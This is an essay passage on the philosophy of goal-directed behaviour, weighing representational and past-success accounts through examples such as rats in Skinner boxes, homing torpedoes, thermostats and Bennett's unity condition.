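# Does acting for a goal require representing it, or can past success be enough?

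## The question and the two main answers

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that occurs in order to bring about some result. The usual laboratory example is a hungry rat that presses a lever for food. At first the rat hits the lever by accident and a pellet drops into a tray. A few days later it goes to the lever as soon as someone puts it in the box, and almost anyone watching would say that it presses in order to get food. Philosophers of mind and action and psychologists who study learning disagree about what makes that true. On the representational view, the rat must have an internal state that stands for food and guides the pressing. On the past-success view, it can be enough that the rat presses now because pressing brought food before.

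A rat's lever press has many effects that nobody would call its goal, such as making the lever click, burning a little energy and advancing a counter in the next room. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants understand what other people do, gives a human example in which an adult swings a little girl around, making her laugh but also breaking a vase. The same movement caused both effects, but only the laughter was the goal. A theory of goals has to explain what makes one effect the goal, and it has to work for rats, which cannot tell us what they meant to do.

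The word "goal" has several meanings. In the vase example, it means the outcome, the laughing. Many psychologists use it for something in the mind. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a textbook chapter, defines a goal as the cognitive representation of a desired state. Gollwitzer, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) point out that behaviourist animal psychologists used the word to mean only a powerful incentive, such as food. If a goal is by definition a mental representation, then a creature without representations has no goals, and the definition has already settled the question. Using the word for the outcome keeps the question open.

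### A cause that comes too late

The old puzzle about goals is that causes come before their effects, but the pellet arrives after the press. So the pellet cannot have caused the press, yet "it pressed in order to get food" seems to explain the press by the food. Philosophers call explanation by ends "teleology", and Capraru gives the standard complaint that if goals explain the means to them, the future seems to cause the past. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought that scientists rejected teleology because they took it to be the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of such worries, which includes backwards causation and the suspicion that talk of purpose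 brings in a special life-force, or a mind where there isn't one.

The puzzle is harder when the behavior fails to reach its goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched, when the stream has dried up. The salmon will never arrive, so its arrival couldn't cause its swimming even if the future could cause the past. Likewise, a rat may press a lever whose food dispenser is empty. Whatever makes it true that the rat is pressing for food must be present whether or not any food comes.

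The explanation must then lie in the present or the past. One answer is that the salmon or the rat now has something inside it that represents the goal. Nagel called a version of this "the intentional view". He saw its appeal, since the cause is the agent's intention to bring the goal about, and that intention exists beforehand. But he rejected the view because biologists also find goal-directed processes in organisms that have no intentions. Mayr gave a similar answer that doesn't require a mind. He thought that an evolved program, mostly genetic, encodes the endpoint of a process before the process starts. Okasha considers the genetic program a metaphor at best, but thinks that an inner state representing the endpoint may still be what goal-directed processes have in common.

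The other option is to appeal to the past. Zerella (2025), in *Teleological Explanations*, uses the heart as an example. A person's heart forms in the embryo before that person has any blood for it to pump, so pumping that blood cannot have helped to produce the heart. But the pumping of earlier hearts did help to produce it, by keeping the person's ancestors alive long enough to have offspring. The cause is then an ordinary past event, or a long series of them.

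### What past success amounts to

Thorndike's law of effect, proposed in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), is the classic statement of the backward-looking idea for a single animal's learning. If satisfaction closely follows one of an animal's responses to a situation, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Timing matters a lot. Thorndike described four boxes in which turning a button lets a cat out after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He thought the cat would be quickest to learn a prompt escape in the one-second box and would almost certainly never learn one in the five-hundred-second box.

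Thorndike defined satisfaction by an animal's behaviour rather than its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach and keep. Psychologists now use the term "reinforcement" for a consequence of a behaviour that makes that behaviour more likely in similar circumstances. Food after a lever press is reinforcement if the rat then presses more, but not if the rat has just eaten its fill and the food makes no difference to its pressing.

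On Thorndike's account, when the rat in the box bumps the lever and food follows, the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it gets a little stronger. After enough repetitions, the sight of the lever sets off a press. By design, nothing in Thorndike's chain stands for food. He denied both that an animal's need for a behaviour helps to create it and that the idea of a result tends by itself to produce the act. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst puts it, Thorndike's animals came, loosely speaking, to "feel like" making the response rather than to "expect" anything.

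Behaviour of this sort differs from a reflex. A tap just below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick, whatever kicking has led to in the past. Lever pressing depends on its consequences, so if the food stops for good, the rat eventually more or less stops pressing. Operant behaviour is behaviour whose frequency depends in this way on its past consequences. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist most associated with the term, claimed that talk of purpose is really talk of such histories of consequences.

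The law of effect is a claim about why a behaviour recurs, and it does not imply that the behaviour is *for* anything. Someone could accept Thorndike's law and still conclude that a rat presses a lever for no purpose, much as a leg kicks by reflex. Defenders of the past-success view therefore need a further idea to get from "recurs because of its results" to "occurs in order to get them", and they usually take it from biology.

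A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped the owners of ancestral hearts to survive and reproduce, and the noise did not. Pumping therefore explains why there are hearts, which makes it the heart's function, while the noise is a side effect. Philosophers call this an etiological function, meaning the effect of a trait or behaviour that explains, through its history, why the trait or behaviour is there now. The best-known general version is the philosopher Larry Wright's formula that a thing is there because it does what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally want an account of function to exclude accidental usefulness, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and to leave room for malfunction. Functions are attractive as a model for goals because they leave this room. A diseased heart that pumps no blood is still for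 pumping blood, so perhaps a lever press can still be for food when the dispenser is empty.

Natural selection takes generations, but the rat learned to press the lever within days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals for functions that arise within one lifetime. In Justin Garson's proposal, an organism keeps some traits and drops others, and this plays the role that reproduction plays in evolution. Reinforcement fits that description well, because the rat keeps pressing the lever and stops scratching at the wall. On the past-success view, then, a press is aimed at food because earlier presses produced food and that is why the rat presses again.

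*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from the lecture notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives an explicit argument for this. If a stimulus sets off an action through a connection of Thorndike's kind, rewarding outcomes must have strengthened that connection in the past. Such processes exist to enable the agent to bring about those outcomes repeatedly. Therefore the action occurs in order to bring them about. But the claim about why these processes exist is already a claim about function, specifically the function of the whole habit-forming process. Anyone who doubts that functions are enough for goals need not accept the conclusion. Others could accept the claim about function but say that the purpose belongs to the process, not the agent.

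Zerella raises a different difficulty. A heart's supposed goal is to pump its owner's blood, but the ancestral hearts pumped other blood. Similarly, the rat has already eaten the pellets that strengthened its pressing, so it is not pressing to get those. Karen Neander's version of the historical account suggests the reply that the goal is something general, such as pumping blood or getting food, which covers both the old cases and the new one. Lowell Nissen objected that a general type is an abstraction and abstractions cause nothing. That is true, but it seems less damaging than it sounds, because particular pellets did the causing and the general description only specifies what the past occasions had in common. The representational view has a similar gap, since on that view the cause is a state of the rat's brain, which is not what the rat is trying to get.

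It is harder to decide which general description is right. Pressing led to a pellet, the pellet to eating, and eating to a less hungry and longer-lived rat. Okasha points out that choosing one link in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and he suspects the same is true of "the" goal. He also warns against treating functions and goals as interchangeable, since it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. In Wright's example, freshwater plankton rise and sink through the day to keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright calls the goal. The benefit that explains this movement is something else that varies with the light. Wright says it is oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely the avoidance of predators. An account that identifies goals by past benefits therefore needs to explain why the goal here is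 the light level, or else deny that it is.

### What representation amounts to

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. If a rat represents food as being behind the left-hand door when it is behind the right-hand door, the representation is wrong. A representation of a goal is instead fulfilled or unfulfilled. At eleven in the morning, a wish for lunch is unfulfilled rather than false, and eating lunch will fulfil it.

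The psychologists Andrew Elliot and James Fryer found no agreed definition of "goal" in their field, so they put one together from features common in the literature. Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) quote it at length in *On Having a Goal*. They define a goal as "a cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. Elliot and Fryer add that goal-directed behaviour is proactive, so an unmediated response to a present stimulus does not qualify, and that the image of the future possibility causally influences what the organism does now. This definition solves the puzzle about timing, because the image exists before the behaviour. It also excludes Thorndike's rat, whose pressing is an unmediated response to the sight of a lever.

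Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes a more specific definition from the learning theorist Anthony Dickinson. He counts an action as goal-directed if it depends on two representations, one of the causal relation between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome's current value to the animal, and if together they make the action a rational way to get the outcome. For the rat, these would be something like "pressing brings food" and "food is worth having". Part of the appeal of this narrower, laboratory sense of "goal-directed" is that experimenters can test for it, for instance by making the food worthless to the rat and seeing whether the rat still presses. Dickinson contrasts such actions with habits, which depend on Thorndike's connections, and thinks that both processes control what a trained animal does. A defender of the past-success view can accept all of this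 as psychology and still hold that the habitual press is for food too.

Ramnerö and Törneke, behaviour analysts in Skinner's tradition, doubt that goals can be representations. They argue that the future has no features yet, so a goal has nothing to *re*-present. As it stands, this objection is weak, because an order for soup in a restaurant does not describe any existing soup, yet the waiter knows what would fill it. Their better objection is that Elliot and Fryer define "goal" by means of "cognitive representation", which has no agreed definition either. The definition Ramnerö and Törneke take from the psychologist Randy Gallistel requires symbols that match the structure of parts of the environment and serve decisions that anticipate events there. This is much more demanding than "something inside that stands for food". How plausible the representational view is depends heavily on which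 definition its defenders mean.

Okasha's reasons for thinking that a representation is necessary for having a goal, and not just one way of having one, start from human beings. People pursue something for a while, switch to something else, or give up after one setback, so their behaviour often lacks the persistence that theorists have looked for in goal-directed systems. Their actions seem to qualify as goal-directed because of the conscious representation behind them. More generally, he argues, what an organism does on a given occasion is compatible with many different goals, so a theorist has to appeal to something internal. This is a strong objection to finding goals in the pattern of present behaviour alone. It is less clearly a problem for the past-success view, which can also draw on the whole history.

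Behaviour that looks clever may not involve representations. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours, during which they lose sight of the prey, and they seem to scan the terrain and plan the route first. Experiments that Okasha describes found no planning. The spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, and the rule happens to lead it to the prey by the most direct route. The experiments can't settle whether the spider has a goal without representing it or only appears to have a goal.

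### Three questions that often run together

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a piece of behaviour has a goal, another is whether the goal is the agent's own, and a third is whether the agent acts for reasons that it could appreciate as reasons.

When a whole animal does something, the goal of the behaviour is usually the animal's goal too. Okasha notes that if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, one can just as well say that this is the swallow's goal in flying south. The same is not true of processes inside an organism. Human bodies keep the water content of the blood near 90 per cent, a textbook example of a goal-directed process, but it would be odd to say that the person has been aiming at 90 per cent all day. A press that runs purely on habit is hard to place. The rat does it with its whole body, as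 a swallow migrates, but the case for giving the press a goal rests on a mechanism inside the rat, as it does with the blood. So it matters whether the purpose in the lecture-notes argument belongs to the rat or to its habit-forming process.

Acting for reasons is more demanding than acting for a goal. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from actions that occur because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. Suppose someone sees the last bus about to leave and runs. There may be a good reason to run (perhaps there is time to reach the door, or the driver will see and wait), and without it the person would not have run. But the runner may feel only dismay at missing the bus and have no view about why running should help. The running is still purposive. On Butterfill's account, infants, dogs and rats act purposively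 all the time without any sign of reflecting on reasons. Showing that a rat cannot consider why it should press a lever would therefore show that it does not appreciate reasons for pressing, but not that the pressing lacks a goal.

People's views vary more than the two main answers suggest. Okasha places the philosopher Donald Davidson at one extreme and writers such as Anthony Trewavas at the other. Davidson argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, so no other animal can act from them, while Trewavas holds that plants are literally intelligent. Many researchers fall in between, crediting some animals with belief-like and desire-like states based on particular experiments. The two main answers can also be combined. If Dickinson's two processes are real, each answer may be right about different lever presses by the same rat. Or, as teleosemantic theories of mental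 content hold, an inner state may represent food partly because of its history of success, which would make past success part of the representational answer too.

The answer also depends on how strong a representation the theorist requires. Okasha says that representation need not be conscious, and that parts of an organism may represent things the organism as a whole knows nothing about. Requiring an *explicit* representation is a stronger demand than requiring a representation of any kind. A visitor might walk to a friend's house by following a list of turns, such as left at the church and right after the bridge, that never mentions the house. If the friend moves, the visitor will walk to the old address, and the list won't help with finding the new one. A visitor who has the address written down has an explicit representation of the destination and can look for another route when the bridge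 is closed. If we say that the list implicitly represents the house because someone wrote it to get people there, then a rat's learned connections would also represent food, since they exist because they led to food. The representational view would then be easy to satisfy and hard to distinguish from the view it is meant to oppose.

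## The homing torpedo and the thermostat: purpose from feedback alone

A new homing torpedo has never hit a ship, so it has no past successes to explain what it does. In a simple design, nothing inside it represents hitting a ship either. But when the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, and a sailor watching from the deck would say it was going for the ship. Some engineers and philosophers think this is literally true. On their view, a system can have a goal because of how its parts work together now, whatever its history and whether or not it represents the goal.

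### Steering by error

Suppose the torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose. When the ship is to the left, its propellers sound louder in the left microphone, and the difference between the two signals moves the rudder so that the torpedo turns left. As the nose comes round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the difference comes back and the torpedo turns again. The error, which is the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship, causes a turn that reduces it. Engineers call this loop negative feedback.

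Suppose the torpedo starts 20 degrees off and corrects half of the remaining error each second. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If the torpedo corrects a fraction *g* of its error each second, each new error is (1 − *g*) times the last one, so the errors shrink towards zero as long as *g* is between 0 and 2. If a mechanic connects the rudder backwards, *g* is negative and the torpedo turns further from the ship every second, which is positive feedback. A correction in the right direction can also be too strong. With *g* at 2.5, an error of 20 degrees to the left becomes 30 degrees to the right, then 45 to the left, and the torpedo swings wider each time until it misses.

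In 1943 the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow based a general account of purpose on mechanisms like this one. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the account grew out of wartime work by two of them on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, they set aside how a thing works inside and looked only at what affects it and what it does in return. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

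Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they clarified it mainly through examples. A clock runs in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works, as it is for the homing torpedo. They kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This answers the worry about the future causing the past, since the torpedo turns because of its present error, not the coming collision.

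They thought voluntary human action works similarly. Someone who decides to drink chooses a purpose, getting the glass to the mouth, and doesn't choose which muscles contract in which order. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, the hand holding the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Because this swinging closely resembles the motion of a machine that overcorrects, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function was to control such feedback.

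"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) isn't quite consistent. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also lists a class of purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct the strike by sight. Perhaps the strike is purposeful because the snake saw the frog beforehand. But the other example is a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, so it never gets any signals from the object. If the machine has a purpose, it must be because somebody aimed it, which is also true of the gun.

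A defender of the representational view could say that the torpedo does represent something, because the difference between its two signals varies with the ship's direction and can indicate the wrong direction, for instance when the ship tows a noisemaker. That seems right, but the difference represents where the ship is, not the goal of hitting it. A thermostat is a less clear case, because a dial setting of 68 degrees looks more like an instruction that may or may not be met. Okasha describes one way of producing goal-directed behaviour in which a system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with the actual state, and then changes the actual state. So feedback and represented goals are compatible, and the dispute is about whether feedback is enough without them.

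Engineers built the torpedo to sink ships. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, revives an old distinction between artefacts, which get their purposes from a maker or user, and organisms, which have purposes of their own. Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent. Fred Dretske made a related point about thermostats, whose wiring serves the purposes of the people who install them. Defenders of the feedback view reply that a system's goal can differ from what it was designed to do. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their example of a weapon that homes in on innocent people against its designer's intentions, and adds that a system with the right organisation could arise by accident. The weapon example shows that the designer's intentions don't fix what the weapon homes in on, but it doesn't settle whether homing in on something amounts to having a goal.

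### Many routes to the same result

Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book on theoretical biology, and later Ernest Nagel looked for a more general pattern that would include feedback as one case. One of Sommerhoff's illustrations compares a chicken pecking at a grain with a fake chicken that makes the same movement. If the fake has feathers and the grain is in the right place, a single peck may look the same in both. But if the grain were somewhere else, the real chicken would peck there and the fake one would not.

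Two properties are meant to capture this. A system is plastic with respect to a result if it reaches that result from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances along the way. Tugby's example is a falcon, which makes its way to prey from wherever in a field it starts and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way.

Nagel put this more formally. He considered a system with parts *A*, *B* and *C*, and a result *G* that depends on the states of all three. The system is organised towards *G* if a change in *A* that would by itself end *G* also causes changes in *B* or *C* that compensate, so that *G* continues or soon returns. In a human body, *G* might be a temperature of 37 degrees Celsius. A cold wind makes the skin lose more heat, which by itself would cool the body, but the muscles shiver and produce more heat.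 A system may be able to compensate for a wide or narrow range of disturbances, so on this account goal-directedness comes in degrees.

The definition is free of goals, intentions and histories by design. It also leaves open what kind of mechanism does the compensating. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who located goals in an evolved program, accepted that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint but thought, as Okasha reports, that it only improves precision.

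### The empty mousehole, the cream and the pendulum

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher who criticised these accounts in 1959 and again in a 1963 book, described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but if there is no mouse, no signals from one can guide the cat and there are no routes to one. The overshooting machine in the 1943 paper raises a similar problem, because it may miss the light every time, yet the paper still treats hitting the light as the machine's purpose.

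The usual repair is to say that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had come out, which can be true even though none did. Tugby describes a case in which this is false, yet the cat is still crouching there to catch a mouse. If a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at that moment, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. One could require that the cat's inner condition stay the same for long enough. That handles the salmon, but not a bird of prey that regularly misses slightly and only wounds its victims, so that wounding is what it would reliably achieve. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" doesn't help if "getting in the way" can only be explained as stopping the cat from catching the mouse.

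Tugby thinks that such definitions probably can't work and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property we cannot define in other terms. But little follows from this about whether goal-directedness depends on history or on representation. As he points out, philosophers have had the same difficulties in defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass, yet nobody concludes from these difficulties that the glass must represent its own breaking.

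The bowl of cream is a bigger problem. Scheffler said the cat would have gone for cream too if a bowl had appeared, so if we judge its goal by what it would have done, it was crouching at the mousehole to get cream. Feedback theorists can't appeal to either of the other views' reasons for saying it was after a mouse. On the representational view, the reason is that the cat had a mouse in mind. On the past-success view, it is that crouching at holes has produced mice before but never cream.

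They can ask for more experiments. If the cat crouches only where it smells mice, and ignores the smell of cream, mice have more to do with its crouching than cream has. Such experiments narrow down the possible goals, but they don't always leave just one. A torpedo that follows the towed noisemaker has failed if its goal is the ship, but succeeded if its goal is the loudest propeller noise. Everything the torpedo does or would do fits the noise at least as well as the ship. Looking inside the system, as Okasha recommends, doesn't help here, because the two microphones and rudder are no better evidence for the ship than for the noise.

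A pendulum raises a different problem. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which obviously has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which obviously doesn't. But the pendulum ends up hanging straight down wherever someone releases it, and it does so again after a gust of wind, so it seems both plastic and persistent.

Nagel answered by adding a condition he called orthogonality, that the variables involved must be independent of each other. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any speed of the arms. The two speeds go together only because an engineer has connected them. A pendulum fails the condition. If it has weight *W* and hangs at an angle *θ* from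 the vertical, the force pulling it back is *W* sin *θ*. The laws of physics allow no other force for that weight and angle, and no part can be disconnected to change this.

Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. It seems to capture a real difference, since in the engine one thing adjusts to another and might have failed to. Other theorists have accepted the odd cases. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Since these accounts treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, they can say that the compass and the pendulum have a little of it. That is consistent, but it makes having a goal so easy that we learn very little about a rat from the fact that it has one.

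In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman proposed dividing goal-directedness into two concepts. Explicit goal-directedness involves representing a goal state. Implicit goal-directedness is a purely causal pattern, which he also distinguishes from evolutionary function. His version of the pattern is close to Sommerhoff's and Nagel's. The system converges on a result, and the result is robust, meaning that disturbances within some range do not easily prevent it. Robustness alone is easy to achieve. Antifreeze, for example, makes a car's cooling system more robust against frost. Trestman thinks that orthogonality excludes the pendulum but not some harder cases, so he adds a condition on the causal structure that produces the convergence. He accepts that implicit goal-directedness does not cover every goal. Someone can try to build a perpetual motion machine, but no system converges on a result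 that the laws of nature rule out, and he thinks that having such a goal probably requires an explicit representation. Impossible goals are also an objection to Larry Wright's historical formula.

If Trestman is right, feedback theorists and defenders of the representational view can both be right about different things. But the implicit goal of a behaviour may not be the one we expected. A rat trained to press a lever will get to it from any corner of the box and can push it down with either paw. If the rat would keep pressing even after the experimenter changed the box so that only pulling a chain produced food, then its behaviour converges on moving the lever rather than getting food. The causal pattern alone would then give the press a goal, but that goal would not support the claim that the rat presses in order to eat.

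### One goal and many mechanisms

If feedback is enough for having a goal, a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees on both mild and cold days should have one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett disagrees. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that we can describe everything the thermostat does by saying that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This single mechanism explains the thermostat's behaviour without treating 68 degrees as a goal. He thinks that when a single mechanistic account covers exactly the same behaviour as an account in terms of a goal, we should accept the mechanistic account and reject the other as false.

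Bennett calls the resulting requirement the unity condition. A system has thoughts that guide it to its goals only if two things are true of some class of its inputs and outputs. First, one explanation involving a single kind of goal covers the whole class, so that on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get that kind of thing. Second, no single mechanistic generalisation covers the whole class. Such a generalisation applies to inputs of one sensory kind and outputs of one kind of movement, allowing for differences in a few quantities such as distance and direction.

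Bennett's example of a borderline case that fails the condition is a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. We naturally say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue will get it. Suppose we then find that a fairly simple mechanism is responsible, in which the fly's nearness triggers the tongue and the fly's position determines the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" and to stop saying that the chameleon wants or thinks anything. He takes this reaction as evidence for the condition.

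By contrast, an animal may get its food by running, climbing, digging, leaping or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These have nothing in common as movements, but each was likely to lead to food, and each sight, sound or smell was evidence that it would. Someone who describes the animal as seeking food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing whether it will dig or run. A list of separate mechanisms gives no such prediction. Bennett doesn't deny that each movement has a chemical explanation, and a deeper one, but he thinks the goal explains what the movements have in common, which chemistry would miss.

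The condition concerns how many mechanisms there are, not how many we know about. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that describing an animal in terms of thoughts could become wrong when someone discovered a single mechanism. Bennett replied that if there is only one, the description was wrong all along. What counts as one kind of input also depends on the animal. We might see several different signs that another animal is afraid, while the animal we are studying detects the same smell each time. The condition can also be met to different degrees, so in some cases between the thermostat and the hunter, talk of goals is, in Bennett's words, "permissible but not very good".

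Christopher Peacocke objected that if a creature has only one way of catching flies, Bennett must say that it doesn't have the goal of catching them. Bennett replied that the objection covers two kinds of creature. If one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement in the creature, he is happy to deny that it has thoughts and wants, and he doesn't think that intuition is strongly against him. If the creature always makes the same movement but on the basis of many different clues, no single mechanistic rule covers its behaviour, so it counts as having them. This seems a good reply as far as thoughts are concerned. Peacocke's objection has more force if the question is only whether the creature flicks out its tongue in order to get flies, because it is hard to see why having a second method of catching them should affect what the first one is for.

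The torpedo with two microphones fails the unity condition for the same reason as the thermostat. Bennett therefore gives the feedback theorists little support, and because his condition refers to what the system thinks, he is closer to the representational view than to theirs. Unlike many defenders of the representational view, he accepts a pattern in behaviour as grounds for attributing thoughts to a system, without requiring that anyone has found an inner state.

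The past-success view fits less easily into Bennett's scheme. A trainer could teach a rat twenty habits separately, rewarding each with food. For example, the rat might learn to press a lever when a light comes on and pull a chain when it hears a tone. The signals don't all belong to one sensory kind, nor the responses to one kind of movement, but the rat has all twenty habits because food followed each response in the past. Food therefore unites the habits without the rat having to think of food. Bennett could say that these are just twenty mechanisms, or that the training process is itself a single mechanism. But the habits don't let us make the prediction about the rabbit. If all twenty fail, a rat with only these habits has no other way to get food, whereas an animal that goes after food *somehow* may find a new one.

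### Mistakes

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) treat the possibility of going wrong as the central feature of goal-directed activity. A blood clot can form in the wrong place, block an artery and kill someone, or fail to form when it should, whereas a pendulum can't swing wrongly. Goal-directed activity has to happen when, and only when, the organism requires it, start and stop at the right moment, and be strong enough without being too strong. They revise Nagel's definition of a part's function as its contribution to a goal of the system. In their version, the goal belongs to an action of the system, and the part's contribution has to be appropriate and timely.

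Hill and colleagues apply this idea to blood clotting. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They respond to collagen, a protein that blood normally touches only when a vessel has broken, and specifically to a short repeated sequence of three amino acids on it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for injury. Mistakes and mimicry are possible because markers stand in for the things that matter, and animals can learn new markers because almost anything reliable can serve as one. Propeller noise would be the torpedo's marker for a ship, and the noisemaker would then cause a mistake.

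The paper avoids defining goal-directedness by what produces it, whether beliefs and desires or a genetic program. Birds may build nests by following simple rules or with the help of memory and learning, and biologists are still finding out which. If a philosopher has already decided that only one of these would make nest-building goal-directed, the experiments can't change what counts as goal-directed. This warning is fair, and a defender of the representational view can heed it by treating representation as a hypothesis about what the clear cases of goal-directedness have in common.

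But a clot in a healthy artery is a mistake only by some standard, and the chemistry alone doesn't provide one, since the platelets did what they always do when they meet that sequence. Hill and colleagues start from goals of survival, such as keeping tissues supplied and fighting infection, and by an item's function they mean its present role, not its evolutionary history. Their standard is therefore what keeps the organism alive. Bedau likewise looked to value to supply what the feedback accounts had left out. The survival standard gives a reason to say that clotting is for injuries and not for collagen. It doesn't work for the torpedo, which blows itself up when it succeeds, so the torpedo's standard would have to come from the people who made it.

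### Whether goals explain anything

Some biologists and philosophers treat all organisms, including bacteria, as agents whose pursuit of goals explains things that mechanisms and natural selection can't. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject this. They think there are two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other is cognitive and occurs only in some animals with complex nervous systems. They think this leaves nothing for a further notion of agency to explain.

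Their main argument is that a goal explains nothing unless we can identify it independently of the outcome. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, we could say that this was its goal, but if it dies, we could just as easily say that its goal was to die. We also can't identify a goal by what seems good for the organism. Male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards. An observer might call this self-destructive, but would have to count offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

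They also argue that plasticity and persistence are too easy to satisfy, since animals persistently tend to die and to stay near the ground. Death is a poor example, at least against Nagel. Animals reach it by many routes, but an animal that escapes a predator makes no compensating change that puts it back on course for dying. Feedback theorists also have evidence beyond the outcome, because they can disturb the system and see what it compensates for. The stem cell's goal would then depend on how it responded to interference with its development, and the answer might well be clear.

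Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that the claims DiFrisco and Gawne attack would need strong evidence, but objects that their criticism is too broad. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, see a more modest use for goals. An explanation that mentions a goal can be shorter than one that spells out every step, and it can suggest hypotheses about how something works. That is a reason for biologists to keep talking about goals, though such a description might be useful without being true.

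DiFrisco and Gawne's scheme has no obvious place for the rat in the box. None of its ancestors pressed levers, so natural selection can explain why rats learn from food but not why this rat presses this lever. If the rat doesn't represent food, its pressing isn't goal-directed in the cognitive sense either. The rat could still have a goal if functions can arise within one lifetime, as Justin Garson proposes.

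## The rat in the Skinner box: purpose as a history of reinforcement

We can tell a homing torpedo's goal from its path, but nothing about the movement of a rat pressing a lever points towards food. Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, counted this as an advantage. In earlier experiments with mazes and runways, the animal ran towards its food, so experimenters seemed to see purpose in its path. Pressing a lever isn't a natural way to get food, and food follows only because of how someone has wired the box, yet the food still changes how often the rat presses. If food is the goal of the press, something other than the direction of the movement must make it so. Defenders of the past-success view look for it in what followed earlier presses.

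### What food does to the rate of pressing

A Skinner box contains something for an animal to operate and a device that delivers food. Rats get a lever, and pigeons get a plastic disc that closes an electrical circuit when they peck it. In the box Skinner described in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), the circuit operated a tray that gave a hungry pigeon about four seconds' access to grain. Each peck also moved a pen a short step across a moving strip of paper, so faster pecking drew a steeper line.

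With the tray connected, a single delivery of grain right after a peck was enough to raise the rate of pecking for as long as the bird stayed hungry. When Skinner disconnected the tray, the rate fell to its original level or lower, a decline psychologists call extinction. Other features of the situation can also come to affect behavior. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hungry rat that gets food after pressing while a light is on becomes more likely to press when it is hungry and the light is on again.

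Skinner described operant behaviour as "emitted" rather than "elicited", so the light doesn't trigger the press in the way that a tap below the knee triggers a kick. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes his remark that "no correlated stimulus can be detected" when such behaviour occurs. Skinner departs here from Thorndike, for whom the sight of the lever sets off the press. For Skinner, past food makes pressing more probable in some circumstances than in others, and it can do so without a trigger.

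Food doesn't have to follow every response. W. H. Morse and R. J. Herrnstein, working in the same laboratory, got a pigeon to peck 900 times for each delivery. When the bird was later put in the box with the tray disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, or between four and five times a second. That many pecks would previously have produced 81 deliveries. Skinner also reports that if the experimenter gradually raises the distance a hungry rat must run in a wheel for food, the rat will run even when this uses more energy than the food supplies.

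A lever press leads to a pellet, then to eating, and then to a longer life. The wheel helps narrow down which of these effects is the goal. The running rat gets no net energy from its work, but it keeps running as long as food keeps coming. If the goal of a behaviour is the effect that keeps it going, the goal here is food rather than better nourishment. The goal could still be any of several things, such as the pellet, its taste or the feeling of eating.

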